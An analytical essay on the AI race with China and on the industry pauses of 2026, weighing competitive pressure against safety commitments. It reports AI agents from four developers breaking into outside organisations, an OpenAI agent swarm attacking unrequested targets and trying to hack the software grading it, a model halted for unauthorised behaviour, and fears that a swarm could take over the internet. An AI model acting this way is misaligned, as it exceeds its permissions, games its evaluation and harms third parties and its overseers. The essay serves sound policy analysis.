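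A more specific version of the claim is that China will build advanced AI first. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began, and that anyone who dreaded both outcomes would at least suggest a treaty. This is good evidence that fear of China did not start the race, but weaker evidence about the present, because people can become afraid after they have begun. Amodei does now propose coordination with China, while insisting that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

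Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race nor much public sign that China's leaders are trying to build it first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some highly capable chips to China. But a government could hide a programme, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if its leaders come to believe the United States already is.

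The size of the American lead determines how much the fear of China can explain. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, they could all stop for three months and probably still be ahead of China. Their distrust of one another and the legal obstacles to such an agreement better explain why they haven't, and Amodei says they would need government support to make one. But he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead, so American companies could not safely take that long unless Chinese developers slowed down too or export controls held them back.

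### States and companies that are losing ground

Rendall and colleagues describe a triple risk in racing to build advanced AI: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war and losing control of the AI itself. A country that starts a race may lose it. Even if it stays ahead, its lead may frighten others, because AI might one day find hidden submarines or stop incoming missiles. A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack while it still could, like a declining power in a preventive war. Haste would also leave less time to make AI safe, and secrecy would make it harder for rivals to work together on safety.

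Rendall and colleagues think that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to "weaker states that are losing ground". A state that fears a surprise attack could let a machine order retaliation, so that an attacker could not prevent it by killing the state's leaders. The Soviet Union built a similar system, known as the "dead hand". Handing the decision to a machine resembles the gambles of people close to ruin, but the claim that it would appeal to weaker states is an inference from one precedent.

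The paper also quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. This is a prediction, and the paper names no official who has knowingly accepted such a risk.

Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it, but they are also less likely to take precautions against losing control of it. If they began to take the technology seriously, the risk of an accident might fall while the risk of a preventive war rose.

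The events of 2026 are a poor test of whether companies that are behind take more risks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by AI systems from four developers, including both leaders and followers. OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic's broke into three organisations, and Google's and Meta's broke into others. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its own after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, so the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard each company looked and how readily it reported them. A fair comparison would need the number of tests each company ran and the precautions it took, both before and after it fell behind.

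Support for slowing down fits the theory a little better. Alberto, a commentator on AI, argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. Both have called for a slower pace and accepted some delay. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader needs less persuasion to pause than a laggard. But a leader that wants to protect its position has a reason to favour a slowdown even if it is not worried about safety.

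### Appeals and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that gathered 1,171 signatures. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their reason was that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, as acceptance under competition predicts.

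John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, said he had signed the statement partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such a statement counters pluralistic ignorance, because each signatory can see that more than a thousand colleagues are worried too, but it cannot by itself remove a company's reason to stay ahead.

The Hugging Face incident also became public in July. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that use computers on their own) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

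This was one of two reasons he gave in September when he called on the industry to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He said a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act as agents or deceive people well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

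Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". In August, by contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

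President Trump rejected the call, saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan is more about winning a prize than fearing an attack, and reassurance about China would not make the prize less attractive. The Chinese reaction was also hostile. The state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation, so a measure he considers protective can look like an attack to Beijing. The two governments kept talking, however. The White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and several leading companies signed a voluntary agreement with Trump to police themselves.

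OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress on safety was too slow.

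OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the proposal called for limits on how far AI may surpass people that could be loosened as safety measures improve. The company said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

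### Did the visible danger change what companies did?

A forecaster who assumed in 2025 that the leading companies would carry on regardless would have predicted none of this. In *People will try to make ASI*, the fictional Bob expects a similar sequence, in which small catastrophes come first and lead people to coordinate. What happened is also some evidence against the view that executives never believed their own warnings, since people who don't believe in a danger have less reason to take precautions against it.

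The costs are hard to measure, though, and the companies also had commercial motives. Customers may avoid a company whose systems break into other people's computers, and regulators may punish it. Anthropic had raised about $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before it announced the delay, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. AI shares were volatile at the time, so other news may explain the rise, but investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

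The delay was also small compared with the pace of the work. ABC News reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 77% more progress in a year than it would have at the old rate. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which would make up for part of it.

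AI companies also kept releasing new models. Anthropic released updates to its most capable models during the autumn, but Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it later paused general releases of new advanced models. OpenAI had halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but thezvi notes in the Thanksgiving newsletter *AI #196* that it had since released version 6.2. OpenAI may have fixed the problem or accepted more risk, and the dates alone don't show which.

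Companies therefore showed some restraint despite competition, but competition seems to have limited how much each would attempt alone. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are so close together in the race, but it is very little compared with the year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. He and OpenAI want common rules for longer or stricter limits, as one would expect from companies that accept a danger because of their rivals. Companies that wanted rules to burden smaller competitors might ask for the same thing, so the request does not prove that Amodei and OpenAI are sincere in their concern.

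Both companies have also promised to stop in some circumstances. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. These promises depend on the companies' own judgement of the danger, where optimism could do the most harm. Outside evaluators could provide a check if they are free to report their findings and if governments or rival companies act on them. Anthropic's promise will face a harder test in January if its safety work is unfinished and its competitors are still training new models.
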